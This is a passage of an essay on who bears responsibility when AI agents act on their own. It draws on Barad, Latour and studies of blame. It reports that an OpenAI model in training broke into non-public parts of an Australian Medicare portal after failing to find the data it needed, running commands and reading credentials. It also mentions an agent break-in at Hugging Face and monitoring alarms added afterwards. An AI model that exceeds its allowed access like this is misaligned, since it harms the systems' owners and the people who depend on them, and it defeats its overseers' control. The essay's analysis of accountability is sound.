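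Barad takes the opposite view, that recognising nonhuman agency does not lessen human accountability and requires closer attention to inequalities of power. The argument follows from the agential cut, Barad's term for the drawing of boundaries that do not exist in advance. People help to draw these boundaries, and every boundary leaves something out, so people must answer for what their arrangements exclude. OpenAI chose which software its agents could reach and which behaviour its monitors watched for, so on Barad's view it is accountable for the routes it failed to consider.

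This widens accountability but gives no way to divide it. The agency that ran a poorly protected website also helped to draw the boundary that an AI agent crossed. Barad can say that the agency had much less power over the AI agent than OpenAI did. That is surely right, but judging who owes what would also require an account of ownership or duty from elsewhere.

In *Reassembling the Social*, Latour denies that objects act "instead" of people, so for him adding a device to the list of actors removes nobody from it. In his chapter on the speed bump, he assigns purposeful action to institutions. He says that the US Air Force flies and B-52 bombers do not, because flying takes runways, crews and planners as well as planes. By the same reasoning, the break-in at Hugging Face was the act of OpenAI, not of its agents, or at least not of its agents alone, and a prosecutor would find that description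 more useful than "rogue agent".

Latour's position is consistent, but readers may not think the way he does. Carro and Lagnado retold the story of the hacked bank accounts with the AI divided into a language model that planned the theft and a tool that carried it out. The user's actions were unchanged, and participants could give each party any score they liked. Yet they gave the user an average of 28 points of blame, compared with 50 in the earlier group that had read about a single AI.

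This result comes from one story and two groups tested at different times, and it concerns a user, not an owner. If it holds more widely, listing more actors weakens blame in practice, even though Latour is right that it need not. Anyone who uses his method and cares about the outcome would have to state plainly who owned each item on the list.

### The Medicare portal

A second case from 2026 shows who is held responsible when an agent breaks into a system that voters care about. In June, OpenAI gave a model in its internal training and evaluation system the task of investigating public spending on medicines for skin diseases in communities in Victoria, Australia. Dinheiro Vivo's *OpenAI reconhece erros na resposta à infiltração no sistema de saúde australiano* reports that the model had difficulty getting the information and took unauthorised steps. It reached non-public parts of a government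 statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, where it ran commands, read internal files and credentials, and saved its own files. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the model saw patients' records.

The model entered the portal on 18 June. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*, OpenAI learnt of this in August, while reviewing training incidents after the Hugging Face attack. It told the government on 10 September, in an email to a publicly available address. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, made the breach public later that month.

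On 6 October Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, apologised to a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney that the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, had declined to attend. "We should have handled our responsibilities better," Kwon said, and he called the company's response "not good enough". The inquiry's chair, Jo Briskey, described the incident as "utterly unacceptable". Like many reports, KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks 'not good enough'* said that an agent "went 'rogue'", but the politicians still held the company to account.

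Kwon called the breach an accident rather than blaming the agent. In Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he says that agents "can be used in an accidental way, which is what happened here". He said the email was late because staff had thought of the breach as a "technical situation" and wanted to contact their technical counterparts. Barad would call this an agential cut, since the decision to class the breach as technical determined who heard about it. Kwon also suggested that Australian organisations should spend more on protecting their websites, which may be sound advice but would have the victims share the work of preventing breaches.

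So far OpenAI has responded mainly with statements and its own review. It is using its own AI models to help search about 50 petabytes of data for similar incidents, at a cost of more than US$500,000 a day, and has notified more than 100 organisations worldwide. The Australian government is considering whether the breach broke any laws and whether to require companies to report such incidents. OpenAI says it would welcome a reporting requirement.

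Kwon agreed that the breach might never have come to light if OpenAI had not sent its email. For twelve weeks after the agent entered the portal, OpenAI answered to nobody in Australia, and this had nothing to do with how anyone described the agent. The public can't blame an owner for something it hasn't heard about, so disclosure rules would probably do more for accountability than rules about how to describe AI agents.

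An official of the US Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, confirmed to Reuters on 30 September that the commission was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. Axios reported that the inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, so the disclosure can't have prompted it. The inquiry is still evidence that officials look to the companies as the responsible parties, though it doesn't show that the companies will be held liable.

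### When denying agency excuses the owner

Calling an agent only a tool may excuse its owners, a risk that Kwon's word "accidental" illustrates and Marxist critics seldom discuss. If the agent is only a tool, people will ask who used it and what they meant to do. The answer, that nobody at OpenAI told the model to enter the Medicare portal, sounds like an excuse. The findings of Bigman and colleagues fit this. Their participants were less outraged by the algorithm because they thought it less motivated by prejudice than a human recruiter, and they were also less likely to find the firm liable.

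The law has a similar gap. Laws against hacking usually require that someone knowingly entered a system without permission. If nobody at OpenAI knew what the agent was doing on 18 June, and an agent can't know anything in the legal sense, there may be no offender. According to the trade publication PYMNTS, lawyers at Frankfurt Kurnit Klein & Selz think courts are unlikely to treat an AI system as an independent legal actor. They expect courts to ask whether the company that deployed it had authorised its conduct. OpenAI had authorised the research but not the break-in, so a narrow reading of that question would favour the company.

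The law already recognises that some things act on their own and holds their keepers responsible for them. Under England's Animals Act 1971, the keeper of a tiger is liable for the harm it does, with few exceptions, however careful he was. Nobody holds the tiger accountable, but the keeper is liable because a tiger pursues its own ends and can get round a fence, which is a reason to demand more of him than of someone who owns a ladder. An AI agent's goal-directed behaviour could justify a similar rule for its owner.

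Critics who deny that agents behave in this way will find it harder to ask for such a rule. Someone who believes that AI is a bubble and that its products only string likely words together has good reason to campaign about wages, copyright and wasted money, but little reason to ask what an agent can reach during training or how quickly a company must tell the people whose systems the agent enters. Kwon told the inquiry that OpenAI now monitors models in real time during tests, and that an alarm goes off if they misuse the internet. He said this allowed the company to alert New South Wales to another breach within 48 hours. Only someone who expected an agent to look for routes that nobody had given it would think to demand such an alarm, and here the company chose it without being made to.

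No experiment has shown that sceptics demand less of AI companies, and some clearly don't. The commentator on Common Dreams, for example, doubted that the agents were conscious but still objected to letting the companies regulate themselves. A Marxist can likewise deny that agents form purposes and still ask for strict controls on them. Her case for controls is weaker only if she also denies that agents adjust to obstacles, and the agent that could not find the figures on skin medicines did adjust.
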